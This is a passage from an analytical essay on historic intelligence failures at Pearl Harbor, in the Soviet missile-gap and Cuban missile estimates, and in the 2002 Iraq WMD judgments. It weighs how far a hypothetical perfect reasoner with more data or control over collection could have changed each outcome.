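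Each of the supposed signals Kahn examines was also fairly likely if Hawaii was not the target. Tokyo wanted ship movements from many ports, and between 1 August and 6 December the Americans intercepted 59 such messages about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. Officials at the time thought the request to divide up the harbour showed that Japanese intelligence was thorough, or wanted shorter telegrams. The carriers had also vanished from radio traffic in February and July 1941, and both times they turned out to be near Japan. Everything Kahn lists that might have helped is a form of collection, such as intercept operators in the Tokyo embassy, a spy at the top of the Japanese government, or regular reconnaissance flights over Japan. He thinks none would have been easy.

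The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) supports him on Japanese secrecy, attributing the fleet's undetected approach to deception, radio intelligence, secure codes and strict security. Parker gives a probable example. On 11 November the carrier fleet's commander sent a routine-looking plan for his ships to anchor in Japan's Inland Sea, when many of them were about to leave for the Kurils.

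In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), the political scientist Ariel Levite tested Wohlstetter's explanation by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. If noise and preconceptions were the main obstacles, they should have caused trouble at Midway too, where analysts also faced a mass of confusing traffic. But the Americans had much better information at Midway, and they used it. Levite concluded that Pearl Harbor was above all a failure to obtain good information.

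The Midway evidence is striking because many of the same people were involved. After Pearl Harbor the codebreakers in Hawaii, under Commander Joseph Rochefort, moved to JN-25. By spring they knew from call signs, direction finding and partly readable messages that Japan was gathering a large force, but not where it would strike. Laurance Safford, who had headed the Navy's codebreakers, wrote in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020) that translated messages revealed the target early in May.

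The messages referred to the target as "AF". To confirm that this meant Midway, the Americans had the island send an unencrypted report that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying AF was short of water. The analysts had identified what they didn't know and got the Japanese to reveal it. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), only nine days passed between the fleet intelligence officer's forecast and the sighting of the Japanese carriers. In that time Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, got a damaged carrier repaired and set an ambush with three carriers, which sank four Japanese carriers.

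In *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, Betts (1989) replied that the cases were too different to compare. By June 1942 the two countries were at war, so nobody had to persuade Nimitz that Japan would attack something, which is often the hardest thing for leaders to accept in peacetime. This is a serious objection to basing a general theory of surprise on two battles. It weakens Levite's account of Pearl Harbor less, because by late November 1941 Washington already thought war was imminent. Officials did not know where Japan would attack, whereas decrypted messages revealed the target at Midway.

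Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, later argued that both information and leadership mattered. According to a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the Americans succeeded at Midway because they had specific information about Japanese plans and because their leaders, after Pearl Harbor, were willing to believe it. According to a review published by Air University, he attributes the difference mainly to the commanders. Comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway can't separate the effects of information and leadership, because both had changed by June 1942.

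### Leaders who discount warnings

A decade earlier, Richard Betts had made a broader argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that the worst failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also thought that reorganisation could not prevent such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and the usual remedies cause new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, leaders stop listening. A leader who ignores warnings can also be right for years before missing the one that matters. Betts retells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied the predictions of war that people brought him every year, and was wrong only twice.

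Such leaders are even harder to judge because, if a warning leads a government to prepare, the enemy may call off the attack, and the warning then looks like a mistake.

Kimmel did receive warnings before Pearl Harbor. In a January 1941 letter, quoted in an essay in E-International Relations, the Navy secretary called a surprise attack on the fleet or its base "easily possible". Washington sent further warnings on 24, 27 and 29 November, and Parker says that Kimmel was not particularly alarmed. But the November messages named the Philippines among the likely targets, and he was watching the western Pacific, where almost all the current evidence pointed. Betts's theory helps explain why the base was so poorly prepared for a war that everyone expected, but not why nobody identified the target. It fits the Israeli surprise of 1973 better.

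### What the unread messages contained

Between early September and 4 December 1941, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in JN-25 and several lesser systems. Parker prints 72 of those that Navy codebreakers decrypted after the war. None contains an order to attack Pearl Harbor. Several describe preparations that are hard to explain in any other way:

- In late October the carriers began a series of exercises with specially modified torpedoes. A message of 4 November arranged for two carrier divisions to fire torpedoes at anchored capital ships, which are the largest warships.
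- The carrier fleet practised refuelling at sea, and the carrier *Akagi* had permission to load up to 600 tons of fuel in drums.
- In mid-November, messages placed the force's flagship in the Kurils, far from the fleets gathering for the invasions in the south.
- On 30 November, Tokyo sent the "Striking Force" a weather report that included the wind at a place called "AI" and rain at "AF". By 1942 the Americans had identified these as Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and Midway.

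Parker concludes that reading these messages promptly would possibly, "even probably", have changed the early course of the war. Kahn replies that this too is hindsight. He has a point, because Parker chose the 72 messages knowing what had happened, and they are about one in 370 of those intercepted. A fair replay of the analysis has to include the other 26,509 messages.

Still, these messages are much stronger evidence than the diplomatic telegrams. Many were sent to or from the same carriers and their escorts, so a reader could have grouped them before knowing what the force was for. The force was practising torpedo attacks on anchored capital ships and preparing for a voyage beyond its normal fuel range, which suggested a target in a distant harbour with such ships. Pearl Harbor was the obvious candidate. Singapore also had capital ships from 2 December, but the Kurils would have been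 a strange starting point for an attack there. The weather report comes closer to naming the target than Kahn's account suggests, although a reader would still have had to work out what "AI" meant. Comparing the reported wind and rain with American weather records might have helped with that. All this makes a firm warning likely but not certain.

Breaking the code would not have helped with messages that reached Washington too late. Hawaii could not decrypt JN-25 and mailed its intercepts to Washington, which took about two weeks. The October torpedo messages would have arrived in time, but the weather report would have arrived about a week after the attack.

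The unread messages also complicate the distinction between collection and analysis. Radio operators had already collected the text, but understanding it took reasoning. Rochefort, in a passage Kahn quotes, called the first stage "the staring process", in which he lined up messages, looked for a pattern, tried an explanation and usually saw it fail. When the reasoning succeeded, it produced new raw information, as if an agent had stolen the documents. So in 1941 a service could have gained the equivalent of new collection by improving its reasoning alone. That was possible because people could exploit weaknesses in JN-25 with enough messages and labour, and it doesn't follow that AI could do the same to modern encryption.

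### Rerunning December 1941

Suppose first that a perfect reasoner had taken over in Kimmel's headquarters with only the information he had. It would have had the war warnings, the traffic summaries and the fact that the Japanese carriers had gone quiet, but no Magic decrypts and no readable naval messages. It would not have judged an attack on Pearl Harbor the most likely event, but it would have treated the carriers' silence as a reason for worry instead of assuming that they were in home waters.

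Some invented numbers show why that could matter. Suppose a carrier raid on Hawaii seemed to have a 2 percent chance, and the carriers would go silent 90 percent of the time before such a raid and 30 percent of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 3, so silence raises the chance to about 6 percent. If a full alert is worthwhile at any risk above 5 percent, the silence alone is enough to justify one. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a detailed model of this kind for Pearl Harbor. They found that the silence was quite informative but that people at the time misread it. The probabilities of particular attacks stayed fairly low, but the possible losses were so large that the calculation might still have been valuable to commanders.

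Better analysis of the same intelligence would therefore have done more to improve readiness than to predict the attack. The congressional investigators thought that the forces in Hawaii had the means to greatly reduce the damage. About 50 minutes before the attack, an army radar crew detected the incoming aircraft, but the officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers. A perfect reasoner already on alert would probably have sounded the alarm.

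With **all holdings**, the result depends on whether the reasoner can break codes. The readable material adds Magic, including the harbour messages, which Washington had not sent to Kimmel. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted by SKMurphy, Thomas Schelling compares intelligence that is too sensitive to share to pearls "too precious to wear". Giving Hawaii these messages would have raised the estimated risk of an attack there, but probably not enough to make it the most likely target. Kahn points out that the Philippines had a Purple machine and the Japanese still surprised American forces there. If the reasoner could also read the naval intercepts as they came in, it would probably have warned of an attack on Hawaii, perhaps by the last week of November.

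**Control of tasking** would have made that warning easier to reach without a superhuman codebreaker. The Navy could have moved people from diplomatic telegrams to JN-25 months earlier. Rochefort's unit in Hawaii could also have worked on JN-25 instead of one of its main tasks, a code for senior officers that the Japanese seldom used and the Americans never broke. Kimmel had too few patrol aircraft to search in every direction each day for weeks, but a reasoner that suspected a force coming from the Kurils could have concentrated them to the north. Nobody can know whether the patrols would have found the carriers, or whether the existing codebreakers would have read enough of JN-25 in time, though the codebreakers' success against it by May 1942 suggests they had a fair chance.

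## Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1962: what new photographs settled

Two Cold War episodes involve less guesswork than Pearl Harbor. In both, the United States eventually got the photographs it had lacked, and declassified estimates show how its analysts' conclusions changed when they saw them.

The earlier episode was the "missile gap", a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. The later one was the secret Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, which US spy planes could have photographed weeks earlier than they did.

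### Estimating a force nobody could see

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December US agencies had concluded that the missile programme had very high priority and might be a crash effort. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in February 1959 that mass production had begun. The agency's analysts had accepted this as fact by June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

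Analysts knew a good deal about the missile, which they called the SS-6. They correctly judged that it weighed about 500,000 pounds and carried a 6,000-pound warhead. But they had almost no evidence of how many the Soviets were deploying, so they projected a force from what Soviet industry might be able to build. The low figures in the February 1960 estimate assumed the output of one missile factory, and the high figures assumed the output of two.

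The table shows the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in successive national estimates, which are the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, with dissents. Most figures come from Parkinson and Potter. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 row come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 row comes from the State Department Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

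| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Mid-1963: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 | 350–450 | 640 | 350 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 |
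| Actual number | 4 | | | 91 | | |

The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961, so even the low end of the February 1960 forecast was 35 times too high.

### Why the agencies disagreed

The CIA and the Air Force had much the same evidence but assumed different Soviet aims. Air Force intelligence thought Moscow wanted decisive military superiority. The CIA and the other agencies thought it wanted enough missiles to deter the United States and to strike first if necessary, and expected the cost to keep it from building many more. Because there was so little evidence of deployment, each estimate of the number of missiles depended largely on the assumed aim.

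The Air Force and the CIA also disagreed about why so few launch sites had been found. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Air Force concluded that collectors were missing the rest. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile work, doubted this. They had asked US contractors what deploying missiles involved, and Inlow calculated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which should have left signs. Even so, the CIA's forecast for mid-1963 was 400 missiles.

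The best evidence for a large force was that the Soviets kept testing the SS-6. But a panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by late August there had been only 15. The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme and considered whether many of the tests were for space flight. The SS-6 was a poor weapon because its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous ground facilities. The Soviets deployed only a handful, went on using it to launch spacecraft, and developed smaller missiles for war. They would have continued testing whether or not they planned a large SS-6 force, so the tests were weak evidence of such a plan, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

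Self-interest affected the estimates too. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, observes that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. Each service expected the projections to affect its share of the defence budget.

A perfect reasoner would have had no budget to defend and would have given the tests less weight. British estimates give some idea of how much better it might have done. British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans' and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately. However, they did rather badly on medium-range missiles for most of the period, and they differed from the American analysts mainly in their assumptions, so part of their success may have been luck. The US Army and Navy may also have been partly lucky. They were right in June 1961 to say "a few", but less than a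 year earlier they had forecast 50.

The CIA also tried adding analysts. In February 1960 Inlow reported that only 10 to 12 full-time analysts were working on ICBM deployment, and that they could not go systematically through everything the government already held, a job that seems well suited to AI. He thought, however, that doubling or tripling the staff would probably not speed up progress much in the next year or two. In April the agency set up a task force of about 30 analysts. The August estimate drew 36 dissenting footnotes, and in October Proctor reported no breakthrough and none in prospect. This supports Inlow's judgment, but it is only a rough test of what more analysis could do, because the task force had not finished its studies by August and 30 analysts fall short of a perfect reasoner.

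### What the U-2 and CORONA photographed

The U-2, a high-altitude US spy plane, first photographed Tyuratam in August 1957. Its pictures were sharp, but it never covered most of the areas where the Soviets might have put missiles. Each flight violated Soviet airspace, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Sverdlovsk, before it could reach suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Parkinson and Potter think the flight would have identified launch facilities at both complexes if it had reached them.

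CORONA, the first US photographic satellite, succeeded that August on its fourteenth attempt. According to Bird and Bird, its first fully successful mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much coarser than the U-2's, but missile complexes were large and closely resembled the launch areas at the test range, which the U-2 had already photographed in detail.

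Wide coverage was essential because analysts had to show that something did not exist. Suppose the Soviets had ten finished complexes scattered at random over the likely areas. If cameras had covered a tenth of those areas, there would be a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that they had missed every complex. Finding none would be only about three times as likely if there were no complexes as if there were ten. If cameras had covered half the areas, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand, and finding none would be very strong evidence that the ten did not exist. The true chance of missing them all would be higher, because planners do not place missiles at random and interpreters can overlook a site in a blurred picture. The argument is also weaker for today's mobile missiles, which can move between pictures.

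By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, few if any of them ready for use. The analysts had been wrong about the locations as well as the numbers. Nobody had suspected two of the five, at Kostroma and Yoshkar-Ola, and many of the places that analysts had suspected turned out to have no complex.

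Other evidence arrived in the same months. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to Tyuratam and that testing there then stopped for three months. Agents later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. The analysts worked out from these fragments that a new type of ICBM had blown up at its first launch. This analytical success weakened the assumption that the Soviets would rely on the SS-6. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was mostly bluff.

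The June 1961 estimate took account of the new missile and Penkovsky's reporting but still gave a main figure of 50 to 100 launchers. NIE 11-8/1-61, dated 21 September, lowered the figure to 10 to 25 after satellites photographed new complexes in June and July. It attributed the revision to "new information". Most of the agencies behind the earlier forecasts changed their answer within three months of getting better pictures.

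The photographs also improved the forecast for 1963. A launch complex took at least a year and a half to build, so pictures of construction showed roughly how many launchers would soon be ready. The new range, 75 to 125, included the actual figure of 91. The Air Force had access to the same photographs but still dissented. It argued that the SS-6's early availability and good test record meant that the Soviets must have deployed it in "substantial" numbers, although better collection had made this assumption much harder to defend.

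### Cuba: the estimate and the dissenter

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles secretly to Cuba, along with a large, open shipment of conventional arms. *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Caddell, 2017) describes how the Soviets hid the missiles. Crews loaded and unloaded at night behind high walls, some received Arctic clothing to suggest a northern destination, and Moscow lied even to its own ambassador in Washington. The conventional arms provided an innocent explanation for almost everything American collectors could see.

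U-2s had been crossing Cuba about twice a month since the spring. On 29 August one photographed new SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, the type that had brought down the U-2 in 1960. The same flight photographed San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, and the picture in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows no construction there.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the SA-2s were in Cuba to keep spy planes away while the Soviets installed nuclear missiles. He raised the possibility with President Kennedy in August and repeated it in September by cable from his honeymoon in France. He argued that such expensive defences made little sense unless they protected something important, and that Moscow was behind in long-range missiles and might want a base in Cuba as a bargaining counter. Few senior officials agreed. The Soviets had already given SA-2s to other friendly countries, so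 their arrival in Cuba did little to show whether they were there to protect nuclear missiles.

On 19 September, the agencies concluded in a joint special estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, that the build-up was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government. They wrote that nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require Moscow to accept far more risk than it had before. They thought a submarine base was more likely.

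The estimate, though wrong, was a reasonable reading of the evidence. When the CIA reran that evidence in the 1967 trial described earlier, the odds in mid-September 1962 were still 3 to 1 against missiles. According to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area only on 17 or 18 September, and the first accurate reports of it had not yet reached Washington. McCone's reasoning was also partly wrong. Holland notes that the Soviets meant the SA-2s to defend against air attack, because Khrushchev mistakenly believed that camouflage would hide the missiles from spy planes.

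### The flights that did not cross the west

By then U-2s were no longer photographing the places that mattered. A US Air Force U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and a U-2 flown by a Taiwan-based pilot was lost over China on 9 September. The next day McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, called a White House meeting. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that losing a plane over Cuba would bring condemnation abroad and demands at home for an invasion, and that the United States might even lose its freedom to fly just outside Cuban airspace. Bundy also asked whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. Many officials still resented the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and some in Washington wanted another attempt.

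The officials replaced the one remaining overflight that month with four shorter flights, two over international waters and two across small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA normally cancelled a flight if forecast cloud cover exceeded 25 percent, and in hurricane season it took until 7 October to complete all four. None covered the interior of western Cuba. A CORONA satellite photographed the area on 1 October, but Caddell writes that the picture was too coarse to identify the missile sites, and bad weather made it worse.

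The CIA lacked authority over tasking, although it had a suitable aircraft, trained pilots and skilled interpreters. Its acting director, Marshall Carter, complained on 19 September that "we cannot put a stop to collection", but he could not change the decision.

A CIA rule made this worse. In mid-August the agency had told its current-intelligence staff not to publish reports of missile bases in Cuba until photo interpreters had checked them. The rule was sensible while planes were photographing the whole island. After 10 September, reports from the west could not circulate because there were no new photographs to check them against, and officials who had seen no convincing reports had little reason to approve flights to take those photographs. In a document released by the National Security Archive, officials commenting on the agency's post-mortem thought that the ban had prolonged analysts'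 scepticism "until the eleventh hour".

### How the search narrowed to San Cristóbal

The analysts had good reason to be sceptical. Before 1962 the CIA had received 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba, all of them false or mistaken, according to *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), a post-mortem partly reprinted in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*. In September 1962 alone the agency distributed 882 reports on events inside Cuba. Many described defensive missiles, which untrained observers could easily confuse with larger ones.

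Three of the reports fitted together. On 18 September the CIA distributed a message in secret writing from an agent in Cuba, who described a guarded area bounded by four towns, including San Cristóbal, where "very secret and important" work seemed to involve missiles. On 21 September it distributed the account of a refugee who had seen a night convoy in Havana on 12 September, with canvas-covered trailers some 65 to 70 feet long. When shown photographs, he picked out the SS-4, a medium-range missile. In the third report, which reached Washington on 27 September, another refugee described a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September.

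Between 1 and 3 October, analysts prepared a target card asking for photographs of the area between the four towns. CIA officers feared that the White House would suspect them of pushing for an invasion, so they asked the newer Defense Intelligence Agency to make the request. McCone, now back in Washington, showed officials on 4 October how much of Cuba had not been photographed for a month. On 9 October Kennedy approved one flight over western Cuba, although the CIA put the chance of losing the plane at one in six. Bad weather and pilot training delayed the flight until 14 October, when the U-2 took 928 photographs in six minutes. The film reached the interpreters the next morning, and by four that afternoon they had found SS-4 missiles.

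### How much the analysis mattered

Some of the credit belongs to analysis rather than the camera. Analysts had picked three useful reports out of hundreds, and these reports determined where the plane flew. Interpreters then had to recognise the missiles in the photographs. Without this work, a routine flight might have missed the sites, or people might have seen only trucks and tents in the film.

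Still, even a perfect reasoner could have saved only four to six days. The convoy near San Cristóbal set out on 17 September, and news of it took ten days to reach Washington. Analysts then took four to six days to combine it with the other reports and prepare the target card. Kennedy approved the flight six to eight days later, and it took place five days after that. The agents' clues were also so valuable largely because officials would allow just one flight. Under the earlier schedule, U-2s would have crossed the whole island, weather permitting, without anyone having to say where the missiles were.

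Penkovsky had given the CIA thousands of pages of Soviet military documents, which improved its reading of the photographs. Caddell writes that they helped interpreters with technical details of the missiles and the way units set them up in the field. IRONBARK, the codeword for most of this material, appears on CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962). The documents also explained what missile units did at each level of readiness, which photographs of equipment do not show. Another evaluation that month, published by the Office of the Historian (1962), concluded that at least 16 of the missiles could be fired within 18 hours of an order. Kennedy's advisers needed that figure to know how long they had, and it depended on Penkovsky's documents as well as on good interpretation.

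In one case the interpreters probably did overlook something in their own film. Kennedy repeatedly asked where the nuclear warheads were, and the interpreters decided that the most likely place was a guarded facility near the port of Mariel. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, which draws on the raw film and later interviews with former Soviet officers, reports that this was wrong. A better analyst might have found the right place in 1962, but because the article also relied on interviews, it is hard to say how much of the answer was in the film alone.

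### Rerunning 1961 and 1962

Given **the same file** as the CIA had before CORONA, a perfect reasoner would have made a much lower estimate of Soviet missiles. It would have given more weight to the missing signs of construction and less to the continued tests. But it could not have ruled out a large force, because most of the possible sites had never been photographed. Access to **all holdings** would have added the Air Force's closely held list of suspected sites and whatever the CIA's small staff had not read. When the agencies pooled their evidence in 1960, they still confirmed only the test range. **Control of tasking** would have meant more U-2 flights, which might have found Plesetsk and Yur'ya a year or more before the satellites settled the matter. The flights would still have covered too little of the country to rule out a large force, and each one risked a shoot-down that would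 end the rest. The binding constraint was the lack of a sensor that could photograph the whole country, which the satellites provided.

In the Cuban case, a perfect reasoner working from the file of 19 September would have reached about the same odds as the official estimate. It would probably have added that even a 25 percent chance of nuclear missiles justified more flights. McCone and Carter were already asking for those flights, so to get them the reasoner would have needed to be more persuasive as well as more accurate. With access to all the intelligence then held, it could have connected the three reports on 27 September and asked for photographs of San Cristóbal up to six days sooner.

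Control over where and when planes flew would have made the largest difference. A plane over western Cuba on the first clear day after 18 September could have found the missiles as much as three weeks earlier, if the sites were already recognisable. The historian Raymond Garthoff doubts that finding them a week or two sooner would have changed Kennedy's position. Holland replies that finding them a week or ten days later than they were found might have changed it, because some of the missiles would by then have looked ready to fire.

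Tasking was also the decision a government had most reason not to leave to a machine. Rusk's fears were reasonable. On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba. An AI could have estimated the value of each flight and the chance of losing the plane, but the president would still have had to decide whether the photographs were worth the risk of war.

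## Iraq's weapons programmes, 2002: sound reasoning from poor evidence

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to its declassified summary, *Key Judgments* (2002), Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

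The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) is the fullest account of the error. The commission was a presidential inquiry whose staff could read every document the agencies had used. The table compares the 2002 estimate with the Iraq Survey Group's findings. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and "moderate confidence" in the nuclear judgment.

| Programme | Judgment in October 2002 | Main evidence | Findings after the invasion |
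|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Iraq has weapons, and most of the programme is larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | About 100 reports from one informant, Curveball, on mobile factories | Iraq probably destroyed its stocks in 1991–92 and had no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq has restarted production and probably holds 100 to 500 tonnes | Satellite pictures of tanker lorries; gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks | Iraq destroyed its hidden stock in 1991 and did not resume production |
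| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its programme and could have a weapon by 2007–2009 | Orders for high-strength aluminium tubes | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and wanted the tubes for rockets |

The estimate was right that Iraq was building missiles that flew beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres. The commission suggests this was because sensors outside the country can observe much of a missile programme, whereas germ and chemical weapons are easy to hide among ordinary industry.

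### How little was new after 1998

After UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the CIA had no agents of its own reporting on the weapons programmes. One senior policymaker told the commission that the agencies were "running on fumes". For a while their estimates reflected the lack of evidence. In December 2000 they saw no major steps towards a nuclear weapon, and through 2001 they had no evidence of large-scale chemical production. The later, firmer judgments each depended mainly on one new piece of evidence: Curveball's reports from 2000, the tubes from 2001 and the lorries from 2002.

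Analysts relied most on their weakest evidence, satellite pictures of tanker lorries. Iraq had used a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra type", to move chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War. In spring 2002 such tankers appeared in pictures of ammunition depots, and analysts inferred that the depots were handling chemical weapons. Because there were many shipments, they inferred that the weapons had already reached the army's supply system, and therefore that Iraq must have made more within the past year. Both later inferences depended on the first. After the war, imagery analysts looked again at one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that they had been watching routine maintenance and supply work.

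Even the apparent increase in activity may have been due to greater satellite coverage. The United States expanded its coverage of suspected weapons sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more lorries. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed, and they had no earlier series of pictures of some depots for comparison.

The three judgments also supported one another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed that drift, because the analysts thought a country hiding germ factories was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

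### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), but would not let Americans interview him. He described germ-weapon factories mounted on lorries, which moved to avoid inspectors, and claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

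CIA analysts checked his story. Contractors confirmed that his design would work, and satellite images showed that some of the buildings he described existed. But an engineer who was lying could have passed both tests. The DIA never tried to find out whether he had seen what he described, because it considered itself only a "conduit" and thought judging sources was the analysts' job.

Signs that Curveball might be unreliable appeared from the start. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his lorries supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators,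 although it still believed much of what he said. That autumn a German officer told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be making things up.

The estimate attributed the mobile factories to several sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, so it went into the estimate. In December a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told him of the doubts about Curveball.

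After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's office had fired him in 1995 and that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports.

### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, so its rotor has to be a strong, light tube. In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA concluded they were most likely meant as rotors. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought Iraq wanted them for its 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

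The tubes had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as the rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had published the measurements in August 2001. But the army's rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions when they called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Their opinion made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, on the grounds that it already knew what the tubes were for.

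The tubes would also have made poor rotors. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that the tubes could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. The estimate cited the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for a less exact version.

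Some evidence did favour the CIA. Iraq had demanded a precision that seemed excessive for a rocket, and the Survey Group later found this puzzling too. The Group attributed most of the excess to engineers who tightened the specifications because they feared their boss. A careful analyst could have given rockets a high probability in 2002, but not certainty.

### How the commission divided the blame

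The WMD Commission wrote to the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments. It named three main causes: the agencies had failed to collect good information, had made serious errors in analysing what they did collect, and had not made clear how much they were assuming.

The balance between collection and analysis failures differed by programme. The commission blamed the nuclear error mainly on poor analysis, because the question about the tubes was technical and the facts were available. It blamed the chemical error on both poor analysis and a shortage of good information. In the biological case, DIA collectors failed to vet Curveball, and analysts accepted him too readily because he confirmed what they already believed.

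Cooper (2005), who had served on the commission's staff, put more of the blame on analysis. *Curing Analytic Pathologies* argued that many of the most serious problems in US intelligence came from analysts' habits rather than from collection or organisation. The aluminium tubes support this argument well, but the other two programmes support it less, because better habits would have exposed the bad evidence without supplying good evidence.

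The commission found no case in which political pressure had changed a judgment. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that the inquiry had left open whether White House pressure had caused the problem. Some of the commission's evidence suggests a subtler influence. The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but, based on other evidence that the commission considered flimsy, still endorsed the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analyst explained that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

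### Jervis's argument

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, reviewed the American and British inquiries in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) and developed the argument in a later book. He objected to the assumption that a bad result must come from a bad process. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The analysis had real faults. Analysts did not test their assumptions, look for other explanations of Saddam Hussein's conduct or admit how little they knew.
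2. Their starting assumption was still reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than anyone had estimated, and had deceived inspectors for years.
3. Correcting the faults would have taken away evidence that Iraq had weapons, but it would not have added evidence that Iraq had none.
4. A faultless analyst would therefore have reached the same conclusion with much less confidence.

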